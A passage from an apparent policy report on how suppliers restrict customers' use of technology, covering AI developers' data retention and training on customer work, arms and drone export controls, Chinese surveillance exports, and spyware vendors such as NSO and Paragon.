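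The ban on private access appears to have held, as Clearview's known American customers since then have been public bodies. It is stronger than Clearview's original promise because the plaintiffs can go to court if the company violates the ban. It does not stop federal agencies or police in other states from using the database, and Clearview can still sell its matching software, without the photographs, to private companies.

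### How a customer's work can enter a general AI model

An AI developer could use one customer's work to improve a general model without giving anyone a copy of the customer's files. The most direct way is to train the next model on that customer's prompts, documents or corrections. That model may then repeat fragments of the text, or it may just get better at similar tasks, which is much harder to trace to the customer.

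Evaluations spread improvements to other customers less directly. Suppose an intelligence agency tests a model on 500 reports and tells the developer that the model often confuses dates of events with dates of publication. The developer can write its own practice examples with the same problem and train its next public model on them. The agency's work then improves the public model, even though none of its reports enter the training data. The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts made this kind of learning possible by allowing it to give four AI developers test data and mission briefings.

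Developers can also reuse fine-tuning methods. A team that learns how to make a model refuse fewer legitimate requests from intelligence analysts could apply the same method for police, or for hospitals that want to discuss violent injuries. Engineers who work inside a customer's organisation bring such knowledge back to the developer.

Contracts restrict some kinds of reuse more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not train on business customers' data by default. GSA's clause can forbid vendors to train on an agency's documents, and its abandoned March 2026 draft would also have reserved customised models for the government. Confidentiality agreements protect briefings and documents, though some contain a residuals clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember. A ban on training with customer data does not automatically cover test results, methods or experience. A customer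 that wants exclusive use of these has to define them in the contract and will probably have to pay for exclusivity.

It's difficult to check whether a developer has complied. A customer could put an invented phrase in its confidential documents and later test whether a public model completes it. If the model does, it was probably trained on the text. But a model can learn from a document without memorising any phrase, so a negative result is only weak evidence that the developer complied.

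### Companies that limited their use of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its new flagship model, Fable 5, for 30 days. Some customers had previously used its models under zero data retention, which meant Anthropic did not store what they sent. On 14 September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large customers were demanding guarantees or cutting back. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) summarised the main claims. 李's *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gave more detail.

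| Company | Reported limit |
|---|---|
| Palantir | Stopped offering Fable through its platform until Anthropic guarantees zero retention irrevocably |
| Nvidia | Uses Fable only for less sensitive tasks, such as open-source software, and its own Nemotron models for work such as supply-chain monitoring |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor | Forbids employees to use Fable for proprietary cybersecurity work |
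| A large American utility, unnamed | Dropped a test of Fable on core power infrastructure but uses Anthropic's products in finance and human resources |
| Novo Nordisk, a drug maker | Allows Claude for public and general material but not proprietary data |

Anthropic had defended the policy earlier in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It explained that it kept the data to detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts, which a system that deletes each exchange immediately may miss. It added that it had "never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will".

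Anthropic also offered a compromise in which customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems scan them for signs of serious misuse. The systems send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the records. Anthropic planned to introduce this in stages from autumn 2026 and let eligible customers use zero retention in the meantime.

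The compromise still falls short of what Palantir reportedly wants. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out the terms for its most capable models, including those released in November, and says the company may change or withdraw the zero-retention option. The document does allow some products built on Claude to offer zero retention to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic, so Palantir could in principle negotiate something similar. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also enforces the retention rule technically, by blocking any account set to zero retention from using a model that requires storage.

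Retaining records helps a developer enforce restrictions on its customers, but it also gives the developer more of their confidential work. Storing the records with the customer reduces this exposure. But if the customer breaks a restriction, it will be the first to receive the warning and may not want to act on it. Anthropic keeps its real-time filters and enforcement systems running regardless, so it doesn't rely on the customer alone.

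Some of the companies raising concerns also have a commercial interest in them. Nvidia makes its own models and the chips customers can use to run them privately. Microsoft has used the concerns to promote isolated cloud systems and its own AI products. Palantir gains bargaining power if its customers believe they need a protective layer between themselves and AI developers. The fears may still be sincere, since Nvidia and Booz Allen have given up some use of a leading model. However, the reports describe precautions, and they describe no case in which Anthropic trained a general model on these companies' secrets.

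### What OpenAI has acknowledged about user data

There is better evidence that developers learn from individual users. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that OpenAI had used some people's ChatGPT conversations to fine-tune its models. OpenAI told the regulator that, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it first separated the conversations from user accounts and filtered out some identifying details. This finding documents a transfer to a general model from individuals, not from a government or business customer.

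A dispute over a mathematical proof made business customers more suspicious. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems and putting their unpublished drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data. When he asked whether the model had trained on their sessions, he got no answer.

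OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denies that OpenAI's researchers or AI agents saw the two mathematicians' work before its release, or used specific user data to solve the problem. OpenAI "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly. For a related set of equations, the mathematicians' result allows an outside force on the fluid, while OpenAI's does not.

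These differences make direct copying less likely, but a model could still have learned useful techniques from the drafts and applied them differently. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether his work entered the training data (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*). OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but it excludes business accounts by default. Whether it was allowed to train on the drafts would therefore depend on the mathematicians' accounts and settings.

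By its own account, OpenAI began the project on 1 September after hearing a rumour, later traced to Buckmaster and Alpöge, that someone had solved two famous problems. That information certainly reached the company, which didn't need anyone's files to get it. Knowing that a problem may be solvable can justify spending millions of dollars on it, and Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI did so. A ban on training with customer data would not cover such a rumour.

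Another mathematician, Andreas Thom, had asked OpenAI a similar question about months of work in ChatGPT on a different problem. Notebookcheck reports that he received a one-line denial, which he now considers far too broad. He argues that it addressed only whether the system could look up his conversations, not whether OpenAI had trained on them. Users need an answer to each question, because a model can learn from a conversation without being able to look it up later.

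Metadata, which records how people use a service but not the text itself, is another source of disagreement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it uses this information "to better understand how our services are used". But 李 reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company uses some metadata to improve its models, including the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises its usage data and doesn't train on it.

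If Chen's remark is accurate, some information about how customers use OpenAI's models helps the company improve its general models. This is very different from training on a customer's secret documents. For example, metadata might show that users often abandon a certain kind of task, which would help OpenAI find its model's weaknesses. But even a pattern of use could be sensitive for a defence contractor, so OpenAI would reassure customers more by listing exactly what it collects than by repeating that it doesn't train on their content.

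### The case for spin-offs

The public would lose a great deal if every military customer could keep what it paid for to itself. The American military built the satellite navigation system GPS for its own use, and civilians now rely on it in fields from ambulance services to farming. For years the Pentagon deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, a customer-specific restriction built into the technology. Users got around it by using receivers at known locations to measure the error and correct for it, and even the US Coast Guard broadcast such corrections. President Clinton switched off the deliberate error in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved immediately.

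Spin-offs also save public money. An agency that shares development costs with other buyers can afford better tools, and a supplier with many customers is less likely to go bankrupt and leave the agency without support. Some police uses have clear benefits too. Many police forces say that sending a drone ahead of officers shortens response times and can save lives. A force can measure whether it gets such benefits, as Baltimore's trial showed when it produced less than its supporters had hoped.

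Wider use can also expose faults. Few outsiders can test a classified model, while millions of people use commercial ones and independent researchers examine them. But a military version may have different filters or refuse less, so tests of the public model may not apply to it. Scrutiny also depends on people knowing that a product is in use. Baltimore's 2016 flights continued for months before the public knew about them, whereas the 2020 flights had outside auditors and faced a court challenge before the first plane took off.

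## Export, resale and copying of drones and surveillance systems

American courts could enforce limits on Baltimore's spy planes because the company, the police and the residents were all in one country. But once an exported drone is on a foreign air base, the seller's government can't send police to recover it, so it relies on the buyer's promises and whatever leverage it keeps after delivery.

### The conditions on an arms export

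An arms export normally needs a licence from the exporting government for that particular sale. Before granting one, the government often asks for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer names the final user, states what the weapon is for and promises not to pass it on without permission. If the buyer later wants to give or sell the weapon to someone else, it has to ask for this permission, called retransfer consent. End-use monitoring is supposed to catch buyers that don't ask.

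Suppose an American company sells armed drones to country A, which later wants to give some of them to country B. A must ask the State Department, which by law can't agree unless the United States would supply B itself. This prevents A from openly supplying buyers that Washington has turned down. But the rule works only if A asks, and B makes no promises to the United States unless Washington requires them as a condition of its consent.

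American weapons reach foreign governments in two main ways. In Foreign Military Sales, the two governments negotiate the deal, and the Pentagon checks on the weapons afterwards through a programme called Golden Sentry. In commercial sales, a company sells directly to the buyer under a State Department licence. The department checks these exports through its Blue Lantern programme, as The National Law Review explains.

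According to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a government that buys weapons from the US government may use them only for agreed purposes, may not transfer them to anyone unauthorised, and must keep them secure. If the agreement doesn't define the purposes, the law lists permitted ones, including legitimate self-defence and internal security. Internal security can be interpreted broadly, and a government that fires on protesters may claim to be providing it. The legal penalty for a substantial violation is a halt to future transfers, which doesn't recover weapons already delivered.

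### What American monitoring finds

Under Golden Sentry, Pentagon staff check most equipment lightly. Those at an embassy must make at least one routine check a quarter, which they fit around other duties. One official saw markings on American vehicles that suggested the foreign army had moved them to an unauthorised unit. Staff count sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices, by serial number every year and inspect the storage site. One inspector told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and looked for tampering if a seal was broken.

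By February 2025 the Pentagon had a list of 158 possible violations, most of them reported since 2019. The State Department is responsible for investigating them, but for 76 the list contained nothing about the progress or findings of an investigation. In one case an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile, and the list gave its serial number, but the official responsible told GAO that he hadn't investigated. Another official couldn't remember an allegation that a military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. Since 2019 the State Department has reported three violations to Congress.

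GAO examined 12 incidents more closely and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the cases were under investigation. Stopping all sales during an inquiry would let a false allegation hold up an ally's defence, but 23 of the 53 open cases were more than three years old, long enough for a buyer to complete several purchases before anyone reached a finding. After the department confirmed one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars.

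More staff and inspections can improve the counting of exported weapons. Early reviews faulted the tracking of sensitive weapons in Ukraine, but The Intercept (2025) reports that compliance improved markedly after the United States expanded its monitoring there. Counting does little to reveal misuse, however, because an inspector who sees a helicopter in its hangar usually can't tell whether it was used to rescue flood victims or attack a village. GAO had already found in 2022 that Golden Sentry was not designed to detect whether a buyer used weapons for a forbidden purpose.

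Less than a third of the State Department's Blue Lantern cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department chooses transactions that look risky, so this is not the failure rate for arms exports in general. Some checks take place before the department grants a licence or before the goods leave, and these are probably the most useful because the department can still stop the sale.

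### Armed drones and the missile regime

For many years the main international limit on selling large armed drones was the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that began in 1987 and now has 35 members. Its founders wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its strictest rules, known as Category I, cover unmanned systems that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting these systems.

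The regime treats a drone much like a cruise missile, even if the drone returns to base after each flight. The American MQ-9 Reaper exceeds both thresholds, so the United States seldom exported it. But an armed drone doesn't need to carry nearly 500 kg. Turkey belongs to the regime, but its Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, and some of the guided bombs it drops weigh less than 25 kg. China is not a member, but it says that it follows the guidelines and that its export drones fall just below Category I, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, an article by the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, reprinted in Al Majalla.

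The United States has loosened its reading of the rules twice. In July 2020 the first Trump administration exempted drones that fly slower than 500 miles an hour from some of the restrictions, according to Common Dreams. The Reaper flies well below that speed. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would treat large drones like fighter jets, which the missile regime does not cover. Reuters (2025) reported that this made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

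The State Department argued that export controls had to keep pace with technology and that faster decisions would open new markets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. In 2020 Senator Bob Menendez called the first change "reckless" and said it would put deadly weapons in the hands of human rights abusers. The association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* noted that Washington had earlier refused large drones to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had struck civilian targets in Yemen.

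In both decisions, the United States reinterpreted its own commitment without changing the regime's text, and it didn't need the consent of the other 34 members to do so. Clearview's policy of serving only law enforcement had the same weakness.

### Who acquired armed drones

In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) studied which countries sought and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. They built a dataset tracking countries over time to test whether security threats, the type of government and a desire for international status made a country more likely to pursue or acquire them. Studying pursuit as well as acquisition helps distinguish countries that didn't want armed drones from those that couldn't get them.

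From 1994 to 2010, a country's type of government made no significant difference to whether it pursued or obtained armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies to do both. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change to China's entry into the export market. China made armed drones easier to get for every country it would sell to, but this mattered most to non-democracies, which had few other suppliers. Countries that sought higher international status were also more likely to pursue armed drones.

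Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, reported that another 18 countries obtained them by the end of 2019. Eleven of those countries bought from China, and nine of the 11 were non-democracies. The United States exported armed drones only to France in that period. After China entered the market, non-democracies were more likely than democracies to acquire armed drones, but sources differ on how much more likely. The article put the figure at more than eight times as likely, while DroneXL (2020), a drone news site, gave the research's figure as four times.

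China's arrival may not explain all of it. The Arab uprisings also began around 2011, and the wars that followed gave several non-democratic governments new reasons to want armed drones. The study accounts for security threats, but 18 new owners are too few to separate a change in supply completely from a change in demand.

### Whether restraint slowed the spread or moved the sales

Many analysts think American restraint on drone exports mainly shifted sales to other suppliers. "Countries that wanted armed drones only had one choice: China," the military researcher Justin Bronk said in The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021). The Washington Institute lists Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq among the American partners that bought Chinese drones. Some also worked with Beijing on manufacturing. Turkey had tried to buy armed drones from the United States before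 it became a major producer itself.

The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, an American think tank, counts 69 sales of armed military drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made about 45 of these sales (65%), China about 18 (26%) and the United States about 6 (8%). Chinese drone sales had peaked in 2014, and by 2021 Turkey was the largest supplier. In 2022 six countries acquired military drones for the first time, and all six bought the Turkish Bayraktar TB2.

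A seller that refuses a sale can also lose influence over how the buyer behaves. If Iraq buys a Chinese drone, it doesn't have to ask Washington before passing the drone on or let American inspectors count it. But according to a summary in India's World of research on drone exporters, China and Turkey use technical safeguards and limit the drones' compatibility with other equipment to manage the risk that a buyer will drag them into a conflict. These measures protect Chinese and Turkish interests, though, which may not include the human rights concerns behind an American refusal.

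On another reading, export restraint delayed the spread of armed drones and kept the most capable ones scarce. The Missile Technology Control Regime was more than twenty years old before a fourth country obtained armed drones. Countries that bought from China instead got smaller aircraft than the American Reaper, and Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, a few years after buying them. Refusing a sale also has moral value even if the buyer goes elsewhere, because a government can reasonably decline to supply the weapon for an attack it expects to be unlawful.

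The 2020 policy change is only a weak test of these readings. If the missile rules had been the main obstacle, sales should have moved back to the United States, but CNAS found that it still rarely exported armed drones after the change. American sales also depend on Congress, human rights reviews and price, and by then buyers had established Turkish and Chinese suppliers, so the result mostly shows that relaxing one rule wasn't enough.

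The evidence partly supports both readings. Restraint probably delayed the spread of armed drones while few countries could make a good one, and it kept limiting access to the Reaper. After China and Turkey began exporting, restraint did much less to limit how many countries had armed drones, and its main effect was on who supplied them.

### Iran's Shahed and its American copy

A country that can't buy a drone may be able to copy one. Iran's Shahed-136 is a cheap attack drone that flies into its target and explodes. According to CNAS, Iran has exported drones of the Shahed and Ababil families to Russia and Tajikistan, and to armed groups including Hezbollah and the Houthis. An enemy can study any of these drones that land without exploding or break into large enough pieces.

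An American official told TWZ that the US military had obtained a Shahed drone and reverse-engineered it (*U.S. Deploys Shahed-136 Clones To Middle East As A Warning To Iran*). The result was LUCAS, a drone made by the Arizona company SpektreWorks. LUCAS took 18 months to develop, and each drone costs an estimated $35,000 to $40,000, according to the Special Operations Association of America's *The Rise of America's LUCAS Drone*.

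The Pentagon announced its first squadron of LUCAS attack drones in December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) reported. American forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran. Iran responded by firing a barrage of Shahed drones at the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, according to Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, acknowledged that LUCAS was originally an Iranian design, Sandboxx reported.

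No export condition could have prevented this, because an end-user certificate binds the buyer, not an enemy who picks up the wreckage. Iran had done the same to the United States after capturing an RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011. It later displayed what it described as a copy, though outsiders couldn't tell how well the copy worked.

Copying was still slow and partial. LUCAS follows the Shahed's shape but works with an American communications system. SpektreWorks had to find parts, test the design and set up production, and every additional drone costs about as much as a new car. The Shahed was also unusually easy to copy because it is simple. A copy of the Reaper would need comparable sensors, satellite links and engines, which are much harder to reproduce from wreckage.

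### DJI's limits on civilian drones

Armed groups can also convert civilian drones to military use, and they can buy these drones without an arms licence. Islamic State fighters in Iraq dropped grenades from small commercial drones in 2016 and 2017. In Ukraine, both armies have used drones from the Chinese company DJI to find targets, correct artillery fire and drop explosives.

DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, saying it didn't want anyone to use its products in combat. This stopped its own sales there, but traders and volunteers brought in DJI drones from shops in other countries. Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that China exported about $14.5 million worth of drones to Russia in 2023 and barely $200,000 worth to Ukraine. The trade in Chinese drones with Russia therefore continued after DJI's suspension, but the figures cover all Chinese makers,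 so they don't measure the suspension's effect. They probably also understate Ukraine's supply, because Ukraine bought many Chinese drones through other European countries.

DJI also limited its drones through geofencing, which uses software to prevent a drone from flying in certain places. The company introduced it around airports in 2013 and added more zones in 2015 and 2016. In March 2022 a Ukrainian minister asked DJI to block Russian forces from using its drones. DJI offered to geofence Ukraine if the government formally asked, but this would have affected Ukrainian users too, because the software couldn't distinguish between the two armies' drones. People also sold or shared modified software that removed DJI's limits, so geofencing was a weak barrier to a determined military user.

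DJI's geofencing probably worked better against carelessness, since it kept hobbyists from taking off near an airport they didn't know about. But it could miss temporary airspace closures. In January 2025, a small DJI drone hit a plane fighting wildfires in Los Angeles and put it temporarily out of service. Aviation authorities had closed the airspace, but a DJI drone could receive notice of a temporary closure only if it was online before the flight, according to Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*.

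DJI removed its flight blocks in the United States, including those around airports, power plants and the White House. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* reported that pilots now get a warning and decide for themselves whether to fly. DJI made the change through an app update that also replaced its own maps with official ones, and it applied to drones that customers had bought years earlier. A maker that can update a product after sale can therefore tighten or remove a restriction, and the people it protects have no say.

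Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity, can help the authorities find a pilot who ignores the warning. But owners of drones under 250 grams can turn it off, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, and the drone in the Los Angeles collision was under that weight.

### Chinese exports of facial recognition

The most detailed study of the trade in facial recognition is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025). They started with 1,300 sources from an earlier report on AI surveillance, of which 313 described actual export deals. They then searched company websites and news coverage, and added companies from a financial database so that their sample wouldn't depend on the earlier report's choices. Software picked out possible deals, and people checked them. The final dataset contains 1,636 deals between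 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China was the exporter in 250 deals and the United States in 215.

A raw count can't show whether China is unusually strong in surveillance or just exports a lot of everything. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies. In simplified form, their model is

trade = β₀ + β₁(China) + β₂(AI) + β₃(China × AI) + controls,

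where "trade" is 1 if one country sells a technology to another and 0 if it doesn't. The controls include the size of the two economies and the distance between them. β₁ measures how China differs from other exporters in the other technologies, and β₃ measures the additional difference for surveillance AI. β₁ was close to zero, while β₃ was 0.474. So China had an advantage of about 47 percentage points that was specific to surveillance AI.

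They used the same method to study who buys surveillance AI. Compared with its sales of other technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American exports had no such bias. The difference is in relative demand, since mature democracies buy more surveillance AI overall, averaging 18.2 import deals each, compared with 8.5 for each autocracy or weak democracy.

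The researchers also compared the timing of the deals with news reports of protests, violence and other unrest. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. Imports didn't rise before the unrest, and the pattern didn't appear in mature democracies or in imports from the United States. This supports the idea that unrest leads some governments to buy the technology, though the simplest version of the estimate is only marginally significant.

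Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline, but the study can't show that the technology makes governments more repressive. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the purchases and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a government's decision to tighten its control. Such governments also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest. Of the autocracies and weak democracies, 1 of the 21 that imported an above-median amount of surveillance AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. These numbers are small, and the heavier buyers may have been less likely to democratise anyway.

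The dataset also records only announcements, so it doesn't show whether the cameras worked, whom the police watched or what limits the seller imposed. The researchers knew the contract value for only about 5% of the deals. American companies might have kept quiet about sales to autocracies, although the main comparisons gave similar results without the United States.

The Chinese technology often began with a domestic customer. Police forces in China bought facial recognition partly to suppress unrest, and they gave suppliers access to government data, such as street camera footage, that could be used to train the software. In earlier work, Beraja and colleagues found that companies that won these contracts became more likely to export. The Chinese police thus helped to create products that foreign governments could buy without having the training data themselves.

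Of the 23 American companies in the dataset, IBM, Microsoft and Google adopted bans on some sales, starting with Microsoft in 2018. These bans don't explain China's bias towards autocracies, which was already present in earlier deals, though the estimate for those deals was smaller and less certain because more than half the data was excluded. The bans probably didn't prevent many purchases either, since 20 other American companies were in the market.

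### What carries over to AI

A seller's refusal matters less when other sellers don't share it. Let s be the share of refused buyers that find another supplier, and q the usefulness of the substitute, where 1 means it is as good as the original. The refusal then prevents

1 − s × q

of the benefit that the buyers would have gained. If 80% of them find a substitute that is 70% as useful, the refusal prevents 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% of the benefit. If the substitute improves to 95%, the figure falls to 24%. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the value of delay, but it explains why restraint on drones probably achieved more before China and Turkey started exporting.

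AI developers are in a similar position when they refuse a customer. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with other suppliers within months, and a foreign government that no leading developer will serve can run an open-weight model, which may be only months behind the leading ones. But even a few months' delay can matter. If a model is much better than its rivals at finding software flaws, the delay gives defenders time to fix some of those flaws before attackers have a comparable tool.

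Restrictions are more effective when the supplier dominates the market. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, China controls roughly 80% of the global drone market, and its 2025 limits on motors, batteries and navigation modules disrupted Western manufacturers. A restriction on AI will also be more effective if it covers something few others can supply, or if all the main suppliers adopt it. But agreements among suppliers are hard to maintain because each supplier can gain customers by leaving, and some major suppliers may never take part. The Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, has never included China.

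Copying an AI model can be much cheaper than copying a drone. SpektreWorks needed 18 months to imitate a simple aircraft and still has to build each one, whereas anyone with a model's weights only has to copy a file. Even after the weights leak, export controls on advanced chips can still limit who can run the copy. If customers only have hosted access to a model, its ordinary replies don't reveal the weights, while every Shahed that Iran launches may leave its enemy a sample.

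An exporter can also withdraw hosted access, as Anthropic did in June 2026, whereas a country that has bought a Reaper can fly it until parts or support run short. If the developer is allowed to read the logs, it may also find evidence of the customer's purpose, which Golden Sentry's inspections were not designed to find. But a foreign government that knows Washington can switch off its AI system has good reason to choose a weaker model that it can run itself.

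## Spyware vendors' control over their customers

Commercial spyware secretly takes over a phone and copies its messages, photos and location. It is the closest precedent for a customer-specific restriction on AI. A few vendors supply it, they say they sell only to vetted governments, and they keep some technical control after delivery. They also have leverage that drone makers lack, because phone makers keep repairing the flaws that spyware relies on and a customer soon needs new exploits from its vendor.

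The best-documented vendors are NSO Group, which makes Pegasus; Paragon, which makes Graphite; Intellexa, which sells Predator; and Cellebrite. Cellebrite sells tools that unlock phones the police already hold, and it objects to the word "spyware". This section includes it because it also restricts its customers and has tried to cut some of them off.

### How a sale works

NSO and Paragon are Israeli companies, so they need the defence ministry's permission for each foreign sale. The buyer signs a certificate promising to use the product only against terrorism and serious crime. The ministry also weighs Israel's foreign relations, so a licence doesn't show that the buyer is trustworthy. In November 2021, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the ministry had cut the list of countries approved for such exports from 102 to 37.

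The vendor also vets the customer itself. NSO says it examines the country's human rights record and the agency's legal powers before it signs. The contract then repeats the limits on what the spyware may be used for and caps the number of phones the customer can monitor at once. In 2016, the New York Times published a price list in which NSO charged $650,000 to monitor ten iPhones, plus a $500,000 installation fee.

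A cap on simultaneous targets restrains a customer less than it seems to. If an agency may monitor k phones at once and watches each person for m months on average, it can watch

12k/m people a year.

If a spyware vendor limits a customer to 25 targets at a time, and the customer monitors each for one month, the customer can monitor 300 people a year. The cap makes mass surveillance impractical, but a government that wants to follow the leaders of the opposition needs to monitor only a few people at a time.

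Vendors can stop customers from targeting phones in whole countries, usually by refusing numbers with those countries' codes. The system logs what the customer does, but the log normally stays on the customer's premises. NSO says it doesn't see whom its customers target, and that it asks for the log when someone alleges misuse. If the customer refuses, NSO can suspend the service.

A spyware vendor could host everything itself and monitor each operation, as an AI developer can on its own servers. Intelligence services have a reason to refuse this arrangement, because a foreign company would learn the names of their suspects.

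### NSO's block on American numbers

NSO long said that Pegasus could not target phones with American numbers. In December 2021, Reuters reported that someone had used NSO's spyware to hack the iPhones of at least nine State Department employees, who worked in Uganda or on Ugandan matters. The phones had foreign numbers, so the block may have worked as designed, since it checked only the country code and could not identify the user as an American diplomat.

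Apple had detected the intrusions, which went on over several months, and warned the victims. NSO told Reuters it had no indication that its tools were involved, but it cancelled the relevant customers' access and promised to investigate. NSO didn't name the customers, so outsiders can't check whether the right ones lost access.

NSO could also lift its block on American numbers. The New York Times reported in 2022 that NSO had offered American agencies a version called Phantom, which could attack American numbers, and that Israel had granted a special licence for it. The FBI tested NSO's technology and decided against using it in investigations. At a trial in 2025, NSO's lawyer confirmed that the company had configured a special version for a demonstration to potential American government customers, which he called the single exception. NSO could therefore keep the rule for most customers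 and waive it for one, much as Anthropic did with its usage policy.

### The customers NSO says it cut off

NSO acknowledged in court documents unsealed in 2024 that it had disconnected ten government customers for abuse. In 2021 it had reported having 60 customers in 40 countries. The two figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate a rate, but ten disconnections are enough to show that NSO's enforcement was at least partly real.

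A British family court case gives a rare view of one of these decisions. In 2020, agents of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, used Pegasus to hack his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers. NSO learned of possible misuse that August and had its human rights adviser, Cherie Blair, call one of the lawyers. The same day, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, got a warning to the lawyers through a different route. NSO ended the contract and later blocked British numbers. The case is the best evidence that a vendor can find misuse on its own, but the public learned of it only because the judge published his findings in October 2021.

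A vendor that cuts off a customer may later restore its access. According to the New York Times, the Israeli vendor NSO cancelled Saudi Arabia's access after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, then restored it the following year with the Israeli government's encouragement. A government that grants export licences as diplomatic favours may press vendors to be less strict with their customers.

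### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, found in May 2019 that NSO's customers were infecting phones through its call function. It counted about 1,400 targets and sued NSO that October. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton, of the federal court in Northern California, held NSO liable for breaking US and California computer crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO had argued that its customers operated Pegasus, but evidence in the case showed that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system carried out the remaining steps.

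In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. Hamilton found the punitive award excessive, as Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reported. She limited it to nine times the compensation:

9 × $444,719 ≈ $4.0 million.

The total was about $4.4 million. NSO might earn roughly that much from a single contract, so the money alone would hardly deter a vendor.

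The injunction that came with the ruling was potentially much more costly, because it permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. It didn't stop NSO from attacking phones through other apps. In June 2026 Meta accused NSO of violating the injunction, saying WhatsApp had disrupted new attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

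On 16 October, Judge Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. WhatsApp had relied on one Meta investigator, who linked 23 new accounts to NSO through their registration patterns, device information and connections to servers that NSO was known to control. WhatsApp withheld details of how he had found the accounts, because NSO could use those details to avoid detection. Hamilton called withholding them "a calculated risk" and ruled that the evidence was not clear and convincing, according to *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026).

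The judge found only that WhatsApp hadn't proved a breach of the injunction, not that NSO had obeyed it. Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in September 2024 for a similar reason, saying that continuing would risk exposing "vital security information". The companies best placed to detect a breach therefore have a strong reason not to prove it in public. Filing the evidence under seal would reduce this risk, but hackers have broken into federal court systems too, a danger that the Atlantic Council's *Any means necessary* (2026) examines for spyware cases.

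### Paragon in Italy and the United States

Paragon presented itself as the responsible alternative to NSO, saying that it sold only to democracies and that its terms prohibited targeting journalists and activists. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 users, including several in Italy, that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware, Graphite. Within about a week, newspapers reported that Paragon had ended its Italian contracts.

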